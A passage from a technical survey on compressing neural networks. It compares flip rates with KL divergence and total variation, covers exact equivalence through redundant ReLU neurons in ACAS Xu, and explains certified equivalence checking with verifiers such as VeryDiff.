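The theorem does not imply that the ratio is close to one. If the original gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 at every position, a compressed network that moves 0.021 from the first to the second changes every choice, with a total variation of only 0.021. Moving 0.021 in the other direction gives the same total variation but changes no choices. The shifted network, whose boundary is at 0.52 instead of 0.50, is a milder case. After the softmax, its average total variation from the reference is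 about 0.005, but it disagrees on 2% of inputs, so its ratio is about 4.

The ratio of the flip rate to the total variation is near one in practice because compression seems to push choices in no particular direction. Suppose only two tokens compete, the gap between their probabilities is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across positions, and compression moves 0.02 of probability from one token to the other, in a random direction at each position. The gap shrinks at half the positions, and 4% of those flip because their gap was less than 0.04. The flip rate is then 2%, equal to the total variation.

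Real text differs from this case because small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and because other tokens also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel. Compression reduced the margin at 50.4% of the positions that were close to flipping. Adding random noise to the original's logits predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%, without using data on actual flips. But a compression method doesn't have to behave like random noise. Felicio warns that fine-tuning in particular may not, and that removing layers already departs somewhat from the pattern.

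### Two tests registered in advance

Felicio also ran two tests, registering predictions before collecting the data. The first tested eight models from the main study on Python code, a new kind of text. The second tested three new models on four kinds of text, including code. It also included compressed models running on the software people use in practice, whereas most of the main study simulated compression.

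| Test | Prediction | Held in |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL | 8 of 8 models |
| Code | Median flips per unit of total variation between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 models |
| Code | Every compression method within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 models |
| Code | Average total variation between 0.44 and 0.51 times the average root of KL | 4 of 8 models |
| Code | KL's conversion factor predicted to within 15% | 3 of 8 models |
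| New models | Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL | 12 of 12 model–text pairs |
| New models | Median flips per unit of total variation between 0.99 and 1.25 | 10 of 12 model–text pairs |
| New models | At least 90% of copies with a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 | 10 of 12 model–text pairs |
| New models | Ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for models on real software or released by developers | 37 of 38 models |
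| New models | Total variation predicts flips on other texts better than KL, with a median error of at most 10% | 2 of 3 models |

The first test was easy for total variation because the registered range was wide, but the results fell within a much narrower range, between 0.98 and 1.05. The test of a shared KL curve was so strict that only 38% of the original data would have passed it, but this doesn't fully explain the failure. Methods typically deviated from the curve by 7.5% on code, compared with 2.4% before, and one deviated by 43%. In a comparison that Felicio had not registered, the typical deviation was only 2.7% when total variation replaced KL divergence.

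Most of the failures for total variation in the second test came from one model, Mistral-Nemo. Its median ratio on code was 0.91, so total variation overstated the number of flips there. The test did not settle whether the ratio holds for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, because 10 of the 12 FP8 runs produced invalid numbers and the registered rules excluded those runs.

### Comparing the right outputs

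Total variation predicts flips only in the output it is measured on. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared five language models at six levels of precision on four benchmarks. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary for the first token after the prompt, but they chose each model's answer by the average log-probability of each full option, so their flips concern a different output. The table shows some of their results for 4-bit quantization.

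| Model and benchmark | Quantization | Accuracy before and after | Flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | Mixed precision | 32.1%, 32.2% | 2.5% | 0.055 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | Uniform | 32.1%, 32.1% | 2.9% | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2B, BoolQ | Uniform | 62.2%, 62.2% | 0% | 0.164 |
| Mistral-7B, CausalBench | Uniform | 53.7%, 48.9% | 78.5% | 0.030 |

The two methods in the first two rows have nearly the same accuracy and flips but differ in total variation. Gemma-2B had no flips because it answered "true" to every question before and after quantization. The probabilities can therefore change a lot even when there are no flips.

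For Mistral-7B, by contrast, the scores that Qamar and colleagues report imply that the original gave one answer to about 78% of the questions and the quantized model gave the other answer to nearly all of them. Many close decisions seem to have flipped in the same direction, which random noise would not produce. Someone who measured only total variation at the end of the prompt would have missed this.

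Very small flip rates are also hard to interpret, because running the same network on different software can change its choices. Felicio found that a 4-bit model running on production software differed from its simulated version on 0.2% of tokens, about as often as two software implementations of the original differed from each other. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland correct for this by counting only the flips beyond those that a restart, a different batch size or a change of software would cause anyway.

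### Whether the changes do harm

People who judge a compressed network by its accuracy can reply, with good reason, that a flip rate counts a changed token the same whether it is a harmless rewording or a wrong digit. Felicio's own data support this. On the model Gemma-3-4B, magnitude pruning and Wanda produced the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

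Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the point as an identity. Suppose V of N answers change between right and wrong, and a fraction f of those changes are improvements. Then

compressed score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N.

If 80 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, and half of the flips are improvements, the score stays the same. If 60% are improvements, the score rises by 1.6 points, and if only 20% are, it falls by 4.8. The flip rate is 8% in all three cases because it doesn't distinguish improvements from losses.

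They tested 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another, including some from ByteShape, the company where they work. Across all the versions, a higher KL divergence went with a lower benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. This result is partly circular, because they defined "closest" by choosing a cut-off below which no significant correlation remained. But the correlations were also weak, at −0.07 and −0.23, among the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. These groups contained only 18 and 22 versions, so a modest correlation could still exist.

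Even in the groups closest to the original, KL divergence tracked the number of flips, but it did not reliably indicate whether the flips were improvements. Nikolić and colleagues therefore recommend using KL divergence to exclude badly damaged models and benchmarks to choose among the rest.

This reply is a sound objection to using fidelity as a substitute for accuracy, but some users need agreement for its own sake. Speculative decoding is the clearest example. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large model accepts them up to the first that differs from its own choice. When Felicio tested this on real software, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems and by about 18% to 22% on code.

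## Exact equivalence: removing only what provably makes no difference

A flip rate is measured on a sample, so even when it is low, the compressed network may behave differently on an untested input. Exact equivalence rules this out within a stated set of inputs D by requiring N′(x) = N(x) for every x in D. Here N(x) is the reference network's full list of logits, and N′(x) is the compressed network's. The shifted network fails this requirement on every input because its second logit is always 0.02 too high.

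Exact equivalence makes most sense for systems in which a single wrong answer could be fatal. Lahav and Katz applied their method to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system of 45 neural networks that its designers needed to keep small. Ordinary pruning could shrink these networks further, but nobody would know in which situations the advice had changed. An exactly equivalent smaller network keeps all the original's mistakes on D, but anything engineers have proved about the original's outputs on D also holds for it. Engineers can also verify the smaller network, which is usually easier, and apply the result to the original.

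### Folding a neuron into the next layer

Without its ReLU, a neuron would only pass on a weighted sum of its inputs, which the next layer could compute for itself. Suppose v = 1 + 2x, and a neuron in the next layer computes u = 3 + 4v + z. Substituting for v gives u = 7 + 8x + z, which no longer needs v. In general, if v = b + Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ and u = b′ + cv + Σⱼ dⱼyⱼ, then

u = (b′ + cb) + Σᵢ ccᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ dⱼyⱼ.

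Once every neuron that receives v's output has absorbed v in this way, v can be removed. Lahav and Katz therefore look for neurons whose ReLU they can replace with a straight line.

Folding a neuron doesn't always save weights. If the line is y = 0, all the neuron's connections disappear. If the line is y = x, everything that fed the neuron needs a direct connection to everything the neuron fed. With 50 neurons in each layer, a neuron has 100 connections, and folding it can create 2,500 new ones. Other folded neurons in the same layer share these shortcuts, so the number of weights falls only if folding removes more than 25 of the 50 neurons. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) also replaces linear neurons with shortcuts, but judges the result by prediction performance.

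### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz distinguish four reasons why a linear function can replace a neuron's ReLU. The simplest is phase redundancy, which means that the neuron's weighted sum is either never positive on D, so its output is always 0, or never negative, so the ReLU never changes it. An earlier method by Gokulanathan and colleagues removed only neurons that are always inactive, and shrank networks by up to 10%. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) also looks for neurons that stay in one phase, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same test to simplify verification problems.

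A neuron is forward-redundant if replacing it changes some values in the layers just after it, but the changes always cancel before the output. For example, suppose two neurons a and b both compute ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs the larger of them, calculated as a + ReLU(b − a). Neither neuron is phase-redundant, since both switch on at x = 0. If we replace a with 0, the output becomes ReLU(b), which equals b, the same as before.

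Relaxed redundancy allows a small error. If a neuron's weighted sum x lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the line that stays closest to the ReLU is

y = (u / (u − l))·x + (−l·u) / (2(u − l)),

and its largest error is the constant term, −l·u / (2(u − l)). For bounds of −1 and 1, the line is y = x/2 + 0.25. At −1, 0 and 1 it gives −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, where the ReLU gives 0, 0 and 1, so the largest error is 0.25. Replacing the ReLU with 0 or with x would have given an error of 1. A neuron that is almost always active costs much less. With bounds of −0.01 and 1, the error is just under 0.005. The user sets a threshold, and a neuron is relaxed-redundant if its error is below it.

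Finally, a neuron in a classifier is result-preserving redundant if replacing it never changes which class has the highest logit. The unit ReLU(0.3 − x) in the earlier two-unit network is redundant in this sense, because deleting it never changes the chosen class. Lahav and Katz also suggest a looser version that ignores inputs on which the top two classes were nearly tied.

| Redundancy | What must hold on every input in D | Logits | Chosen class |
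|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | The neuron stays in one phase | Same | Same |
| Forward | The change cancels before the output | Same | Same |
| Relaxed | A line stays close to the neuron's ReLU | May change by a bounded amount | May change |
| Result-preserving | The highest logit stays the highest | May change by any amount | Same |

Only phase and forward redundancy are exact.

### Bounds, simulations and proofs

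Proving that a property holds for every input is slow, so Lahav and Katz start with the faster steps. They first use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The program uses a simplified description of the network that allows every value the real network can produce and perhaps some others, so the bounds may be too wide but never too narrow. If the bounds show that a neuron stays in one phase, Lahav and Katz remove it immediately.

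The next step is to run the network on many random inputs, which can quickly rule out phase-redundancy in a neuron but can't prove it. A neuron isn't phase-redundant if one input switches it on and another switches it off.

Marabou, a verification program, checks the remaining neurons. For phase redundancy, a neuron can be removed if Marabou proves that no input in D makes its weighted sum positive (or negative). For forward and result-preserving redundancy, Marabou takes two copies of the rest of the network, one with the neuron and one with its replacement, and searches for an input on which their outputs or chosen classes differ.

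Relaxed redundancy doesn't need this search, because the bounds give each neuron's error directly. The method removes the neurons with the smallest errors first and recalculates a bound on the total output error each time, until that bound reaches the user's limit.

### Results on collision avoidance

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table shows how many neurons Lahav and Katz could remove over the whole input domain, using only phase and relaxed redundancy. Each relaxed row also includes the phase-redundant neurons.

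| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | 4.0% | 0 |
| Always inactive or always active | 4.2% | 0 |
| Relaxed, threshold 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Relaxed, threshold 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Relaxed, threshold 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

In a network of 310 neurons, 4.2% is about 13 neurons and 4.9% is about 15. Removing two more neurons therefore raised the bound from 0 to 525.1, even though each replacement is off by at most 0.01. The bound grows this fast because the calculation assumes that errors never cancel and that every later layer multiplies them by its weights. For example, if each layer has 50 neurons, all the weights are 1, and every neuron in one layer is off by 0.01, the next layer's neurons could each be off by 0.5 and those in the layer after that by 25. Lahav and Katz say that their bounds are far from tight, so the real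 error is probably much smaller. But a safety case can use only the proven bound, and a bound of 525 is too large to be of much use.

They got much further by dividing the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal intervals, which splits the domain into 8⁵ = 32,768 parts, and simplifying a separate copy of the network for each part. This helps because a neuron that switches on somewhere in the full domain often stays in one phase throughout a small part of it. To evaluate an input, a program finds the part it belongs to and runs that part's network. The result is a decomposed network whose components are combined simply by selecting one for each input.

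The bounds alone showed that, on average, 67.3% of the neurons in each part were phase-redundant. Lahav and Katz then ran the full process on 50 randomly chosen parts. The bounds settled 68.5% of the neurons in these parts, and 100,000 random inputs per part ruled out phase redundancy for another 26.4%. Marabou checked the remaining 5.1% and proved 1.7% phase-redundant. A further search for result-preserving neurons brought the total removed to 82.5%. Another 7.2% remained undecided because Marabou ran out of time.

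In their introduction, Lahav and Katz give a lower figure, a reduction of up to 71% with identical outputs "up to a prescribed tolerance". The two figures probably count different things. The 82.5% consists of 70.2% that were phase-redundant, whose removal leaves the logits unchanged, and 12.3% that were result-preserving, whose removal preserves only the chosen class. The 71% is close to the 70.2%, although Lahav and Katz don't explain the difference. For exact equivalence, the relevant figure is about 70%.

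Individual parts varied widely around the averages. In some, every hidden neuron could be removed, leaving a linear function, while in another only 58% could. Slicing also reduces computation but increases storage. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. A linear function from five inputs to five outputs needs 30 numbers, so even if all 32,768 parts were linear, storing them would take about 983,000 numbers, or 74 times as many. Slicing also depends on having few inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, halving each pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. Lahav and Katz suggest slicing the values in a small intermediate layer instead, but they didn't test this.

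### Redundant alone but not together

A neuron may be redundant only as long as another neuron remains. In the network that outputs the larger of a and b, removing either neuron leaves the output unchanged, but removing both makes it always 0. The same can happen with the class a network chooses. Suppose the winning class leads by 0.5, and two neurons each add 0.3 to that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 0.2, but removing both puts the class 0.1 behind.

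Phase-redundant neurons can all be removed at once, because replacing one leaves every value in the network unchanged and the proofs about the others still hold. Removing a neuron of another kind changes values that the other proofs relied on, so the remaining neurons need to be checked again, either one at a time or as a set.

Finding the largest set of neurons that can be removed together is hard, so Lahav and Katz used a greedy search. They first checked each neuron separately for result-preserving redundancy. They then removed as many as they could without finding a random input on which the class changed, and used Marabou to verify the whole set. This worked in 75% of the parts they checked.

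### Merging neurons that always agree

Other methods use only the weights to find neurons that duplicate each other, so they don't have to search the inputs or run a verifier. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts bisimulation, which computer scientists use to decide when two states of a system behave alike. The method divides each layer into groups. Two neurons can share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

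Suppose neurons p and q form a group, so they always have the same value, v. In the next layer, r takes p with weight 1 and q with weight 3, while s takes both with weight 2. Both r and s receive 4v, so if their biases match and they have no other inputs, they are always equal too. We can then merge p with q and r with s, and connect the two merged neurons with a weight of 4. For any later neuron that used both r and s, we add its two weights together.

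Prabhakar gives an algorithm that starts with each layer as one group and keeps splitting groups whose members differ. It produces the smallest network possible with this kind of merging, and the proof holds for all inputs and all activation functions. But trained networks rarely contain neurons that can be merged this way. In the first hidden layer, two neurons can merge only if their weights from every input are identical, and Prabhakar acknowledges that for many networks the reduction is small.

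Lumping can remove slightly more neurons. Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping*, used the fact that ReLU(ρy) = ρ·ReLU(y) for any positive ρ. Two neurons can therefore merge if the weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. For example, ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3) is always three times ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1). If a later neuron multiplies the larger output by 2 and the smaller by 5, we can delete the neuron with the larger output and raise the other's weight to 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. An algorithm can find all such merges in time proportional to the number of connections.

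It would be useful to also remove any neuron whose weights are a combination of several others' weights, but this can change the network's output because the ReLU of a sum doesn't always equal the sum of the ReLUs. If y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −1, then ReLU(y₁ + y₂) is 1, while ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) is 2. The two are equal only when y₁ and y₂ don't have opposite signs.

Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024) tested this limit on small networks in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*. They overwrote most of the weights in a 128-neuron layer with combinations of the rest, then retrained the other layers. When all the layer's weights were positive, they could remove every redundant neuron without any loss, and an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) shrank from 205,856 parameters to 116,144. When the weights had mixed signs, accuracy fell quickly. These experiments confirm the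 algebra, but they don't show how much redundancy ordinary training produces, because the researchers added the redundancy themselves. The layer with positive weights is also a special case. Its inputs are never negative, so its neurons are always active unless they have negative biases. Lahav and Katz's test for phase redundancy would also have found these always-active neurons.

Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which biases and total incoming weights within a group may differ by up to δ. This version has no single smallest network. For example, if three neurons each have one incoming weight, with values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, then a δ of 0.2 allows the middle one to merge with either neighbour, but not all three to merge together.

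The approximate version comes with a bound on how far any output can move. For a ReLU network with k layers after the input, let a be the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight. The outputs then differ by at most

b·((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1), with b = (gL‖x‖ + 1)·δ.

Here g is the largest number of groups in a layer, ‖x‖ is the largest absolute input value, and L limits how much the network can magnify its inputs. The bound is 0 when δ is 0, and otherwise grows exponentially with depth. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, with k = 7 and no weight above 1, a is 50 and the fraction is about 10¹², so a δ of one millionth gives a bound of more than a million. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this formula by joining the two networks into one and computing what the combined network can output.

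### Recoding the weights of language models

Recent exact methods for large language models remove no neurons. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) instead compress how the weights are stored. Most language models use a 16-bit format called BFloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for its digits. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values occur, and a few of those account for most weights, so the eight-bit exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information.

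DFloat11, a format from Zhang and colleagues, gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, which reduces the average weight to about 11 bits. The computer restores each matrix to its original form just before using it. Llama-3.1-405B shrinks from 812 to 551 gigabytes and fits on a single machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors. The outputs are identical bit for bit because the computer does the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that users therefore don't have to test what quantization has changed in each new setting.

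This approach can't compress weights much further. *ZipServ* (2026) calculates a theoretical limit on the compression ratio of about 1.51 to 1, a saving of 34%. The approach also doesn't combine well with quantization. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that weights in a fixed low-bit format no longer have an eight-bit exponent to compress.

Lahav and Katz, Prabhakar, and Ressi and colleagues prove a weaker equivalence than bit-for-bit identity. Their proofs treat weights as real numbers, but computers round. Folding a neuron multiplies weights together and changes the order of additions, so the smaller network's outputs may differ from the original's in the last digits, which could change the predicted class when two classes are nearly tied.

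The method in Koike-Akino's *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) changes a model's weights without changing its function, in the hope that an ordinary file compressor will do better on the new ones. For instance, it can reorder the neurons in a layer, or multiply one set of weights by a number and divide another set by the same number. To avoid rounding, it rescales by powers of two, which normally change only the exponent of a binary number. Koike-Akino counts a result as strictly exact only if the outputs on a sample of inputs also match with zero error.

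### What exactness costs

In Koike-Akino's study, the search saved far less space when it had to preserve the model's outputs exactly. For a language model with 135 million parameters, the exact search saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208.5 million, or 0.007%. When small changes to the outputs were allowed, the search saved 6.2%, and the most likely next token stayed the same at 97.3% of positions in a test on encyclopedia text. With a looser limit it saved 20.8%, at an average KL divergence of 0.010. The saving reached 23.4% for a larger model.

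Exact methods also save less than approximate ones in other comparisons, although these measure different things. DFloat11 saves 30% of a model's storage, compared with about 75% for 4-bit quantization. Exact methods removed 4.2% of the neurons in ACAS Xu when the outputs had to match over the whole input domain, while Wanda removed half of a large language model's weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

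Part of the gap may be due to the tests rather than the networks, because a network can contain redundancy that none of these tests detects. For example, ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − x) always equals x − 0.3, so both neurons could be replaced by that linear function without changing the output. But each neuron switches phase at 0.3, so neither is phase-redundant, and deleting or linearising just one of them changes the output. Lumping also misses the pair, because it requires one neuron's weights to be a positive multiple of the other's, and here the factor is −1. The true amount of exact redundancy could therefore be higher than the 4.2% the tests found.

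There is probably no efficient way to find everything that can be removed without changing the network's function. Minimising the number of neurons is NP-hard even with two hidden layers, according to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026). Even checking whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers, as *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows.

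Some researchers therefore accept approximate redundancy. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) removes neurons that are almost always off, for example on at least 99% of sampled inputs, and merges neurons that are similar but not identical. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a much narrower network can stay within a small error of the original everywhere in a bounded domain.

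## Certified agreement within a tolerance

Exact methods save little, partly because every change they make needs a proof. A developer can instead compress a network by any method, retrain it if that helps, and then use a verifier to check how far its outputs can differ from the reference network's. The verifier needs only the two finished networks, a set of inputs and a tolerance. This approach suits the methods that shrink networks the most, since nearly all of them change the outputs a little.

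As with exact equivalence, results proved for the reference network carry over to the compressed one, but they weaken by the tolerance. If one of the reference network's outputs is always at least 1 on some set of inputs, and compression changes no output by more than 0.05 there, that output is always at least 0.95 in the compressed network. Teuber and colleagues add that agreement is comparatively easy to specify. Formally defining which images show a handwritten 7 is harder than requiring two networks to give the same answer.

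A failed check can be used to repair the compressed network. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024), Mo, Yang and colleagues merge the original and compressed networks into one whose output is the difference between theirs, and compute how large this difference can get. If it is too large, they retrain the compressed network to reduce it and check again, until the difference is within the tolerance or time runs out.

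### Four definitions

Let N(x) and N′(x) again be the logits of the reference and compressed networks. For every x in the certified set D, epsilon-equivalence requires |Nᵢ(x) − N′ᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for each class i, while top-1 equivalence requires only that both networks choose the same class. According to Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, epsilon-equivalence is particularly suitable for networks that predict quantities, and top-1 equivalence for classifiers.

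Both definitions must hold for every input in D, but two newer ones allow exceptions. Confidence-based equivalence, which Teuber and colleagues call δ-top-1 equivalence, requires the two networks to choose the same class only where the reference network gives some class a probability of at least δ, with δ between 0.5 and 1. They reason that a user who trusts the reference network enough to imitate it can also trust its confidence. Li and colleagues' method, SimCert, certifies ε-γ similarity, which requires the outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of D, measured by volume.

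The shifted and spiked networks from the introduction show how much these definitions differ on the same pair. Here D is the set of all inputs between 0 and 1.

| Definition | Shifted network | Spiked network |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-equivalence | Holds for ε = 0.02 | Holds only for ε above 0.4 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Fails | Fails |
| Confidence-based equivalence | Holds from about δ = 0.505, which covers 96% of inputs | Holds from about δ = 0.60, which covers 18% of inputs |
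| ε-γ similarity with ε = 0.01 | Fails for every γ | Holds for γ just under 99% |

The shifted network does well on epsilon-equivalence because its error, though present on every input, is always small. The spiked network does well on ε-γ similarity because it makes large errors on very few inputs. It does poorly on confidence-based equivalence because the reference network is about 60% confident at the spike. To exclude the spike, δ must exceed that level, and the guarantee then no longer covers any input on which the reference network's confidence is below δ.

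### When close logits mean the same choice

An epsilon certificate also guarantees the chosen class, provided the reference network's margin is large enough. Suppose no logit moves by more than ε, and the reference network chooses class k with a margin above 2ε. For any other class j,

N′ₖ − N′ⱼ ≥ (Nₖ − ε) − (Nⱼ + ε) = (Nₖ − Nⱼ) − 2ε > 0.

The last step holds because Nₖ − Nⱼ is at least the margin. So the compressed network also chooses k.

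For the shifted network, ε is 0.02, so its choice can change only where the reference network's margin is at most 0.04. The margin at x is |x − 0.5|, so the rule guarantees agreement below 0.46 and above 0.54, or on 92% of inputs. The networks actually agree on 98%, more than the rule guarantees, because only one logit moved. If the first logit had also fallen by 0.02, the boundary would have moved to 0.54, the furthest the rule allows. A verifier can guarantee agreement on more inputs by bounding the change in the gap between two logits instead of the change in each logit. For the spiked network, the rule guarantees nothing, because ε is above 0.4, which requires a margin above 0.8, and no input has a margin above 0.5.

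Teuber and colleagues prove that if a network gives a class a probability of at least δ, that class's logit leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Under the rule, a certificate with ε = 1, the tolerance in their tests on handwritten digits, therefore guarantees that both networks choose the same class wherever the reference network is more than 88% confident. The certificate does not guarantee agreement on inputs with small margins, which the boundary contract of Lee and colleagues concerns.

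### Hard in the worst case

Teuber and colleagues (2021) proved that deciding epsilon-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it and comparing the outputs. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

The proof starts from a question already known to be hard, which is whether any input in a given set makes a network's output satisfy certain linear conditions. It takes that network as the reference and builds the second network by adding an encoding of the conditions to a copy, so that the two outputs differ by ε or more for some input exactly when the conditions can be met. A fast test for ε-equivalence would therefore also answer the original question.

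Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. Ties between classes made the proof harder, so they first had to show that the single-network question stays hard when all its conditions are strict inequalities. Confidence-based equivalence is at least as hard, but they could not show that it is in coNP, because the softmax function is not piecewise linear.

These results rule out a verifier that is always right, always finishes and is fast on every pair of networks, but such a verifier could still be fast on the pairs people care about. Most of the difficulty comes from unstable units, whose ReLU is on for some inputs in D and off for others. Ten unstable units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 100 allow up to about 10³⁰. If D is small, as in Lahav and Katz's slices, there may be few combinations to check.

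The 2021 paper's own method, geometric path enumeration, works through these combinations exactly. It pushes a whole set of inputs through the first network and splits the set whenever a unit could be either on or off, so the first network is linear on each resulting piece. It then pushes each piece through the second network, splitting again where necessary, and compares the two linear functions. The first version took about 15 hours on nine test problems, so Teuber and colleagues then replaced some of the splits with approximations.

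Approximation is the other way to get around the hardness results. A verifier can overestimate how far apart the networks' outputs might be and still be sound, as long as it never underestimates the distance, but it may fail to prove some true statements.

### Following the difference through the layers

The simplest approximation is to bound each network's outputs separately and subtract, but this gives loose bounds even for a single unit. Suppose the reference network computes ReLU(x) and the compressed network computes ReLU(0.9x), for x between −1 and 1. The first output lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, so subtracting the ranges bounds the difference between −0.9 and 1. The true difference is never more than 0.1. The bounds are loose because they include cases where x = 1 in one network and x = −1 in the other, although both always receive the same input.

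A zonotope keeps some of this information. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. The input in the example is x = e₁. The verifier replaces the ReLU with the closest line, as in the relaxed redundancy of Lahav and Katz, and adds a new variable for the error. This gives

ReLU(x) ≈ 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂,
ReLU(0.9x) ≈ 0.225 + 0.45e₁ + 0.225e₃.

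Subtracting these leaves 0.025 + 0.05e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.225e₃, which lies between −0.50 and 0.55. The shared variable e₁ nearly cancels, but the error variables e₂ and e₃ don't, because the verifier doesn't track how the errors are related.

Differential verification, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced in 2020, also tracks a separate bound on the difference itself. In the example, the difference before the ReLU is x − 0.9x = 0.1e₁. A ReLU can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. VeryDiff, the verifier of Teuber and colleagues, stores this bound as a third zonotope, which here is 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄.

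The next layer multiplies these outputs by its weights. If y and y′ are the two outputs and w and w′ the two weights, then

wy − w′y′ = w(y − y′) + (w − w′)y′.

The first term scales up the difference so far, and the second adds the contribution of the changed weight. With w = 2 and w′ = 1.9, the difference is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.29, reached at x = 1. Subtracting the two separate zonotopes would give a bound of 1.145. The bounds stay tight as long as w − w′ is small, as it usually is when a network has lost only a few weights or been slightly retrained.

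VeryDiff repeats these two steps through all the layers. A ReLU can be always on, always off or unstable in each network, which makes nine cases for the pair. Only three of them add a new error variable to the difference. Where pruning has removed units, rows of zeros keep the layers aligned. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and tries each half separately. The bounds get tighter on smaller regions, but the process isn't guaranteed to finish.

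### Why this doesn't help with top-1 equivalence

A tight bound on the difference proves epsilon-equivalence directly, but it rarely helps prove that the chosen class stays the same. Suppose compression changes the gap between two logits by at most 0.1. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the reference network's gap is almost zero, and there the bound only shows that the compressed network's gap is above −0.1, so the choice could still flip. A bound of 0.001 would have the same problem.

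Confidence-based equivalence avoids this problem. With δ = 0.9, the reference network's gap is at least ln 9 (about 2.2), so any smaller bound on the change in the gap is enough to keep the top class the same. Teuber and colleagues designed the definition partly for this reason. They also point out that top-1 equivalence is usually false on large regions, because pruning inevitably moves the decision boundary somewhere.

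Their experiments support this account. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, tracking the difference raised the number of epsilon-equivalence proofs from 23 to 352. For top-1 equivalence, it lowered the number from 895 to 885, because the extra computation took time without helping the proofs.

### What VeryDiff proved

The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks. Teuber and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to pairs of networks by joining each pair into one network.

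| Networks | Hidden units | Property | Questions | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 |
| Particle jets | 40–160 | Same choice above confidence δ | 1,600 | 77 | 18 |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff also found counterexamples for 153 questions, so it settled all but three. On the digit networks, it found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN (62 versus 110).

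The jet networks sort jets, which are sprays of particles, into five types using 16 measurements. Detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider produce more data than anyone can store, and a small network could help decide within strict time limits which events to keep. Teuber and colleagues pruned between 10% and 50% of the units, retrained the networks, and checked agreement at eight confidence thresholds on boxes of five sizes.

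VeryDiff found proofs for 327.8% more of these questions than α,β-CROWN and was a median of 324.5 times faster. The median covers only the questions that both tools solved, of which there were at most 18. Teuber and colleagues also ran every tool on a single processor thread, although α,β-CROWN normally uses graphics processors. The difference in the number of proofs is therefore more informative than the speedup.

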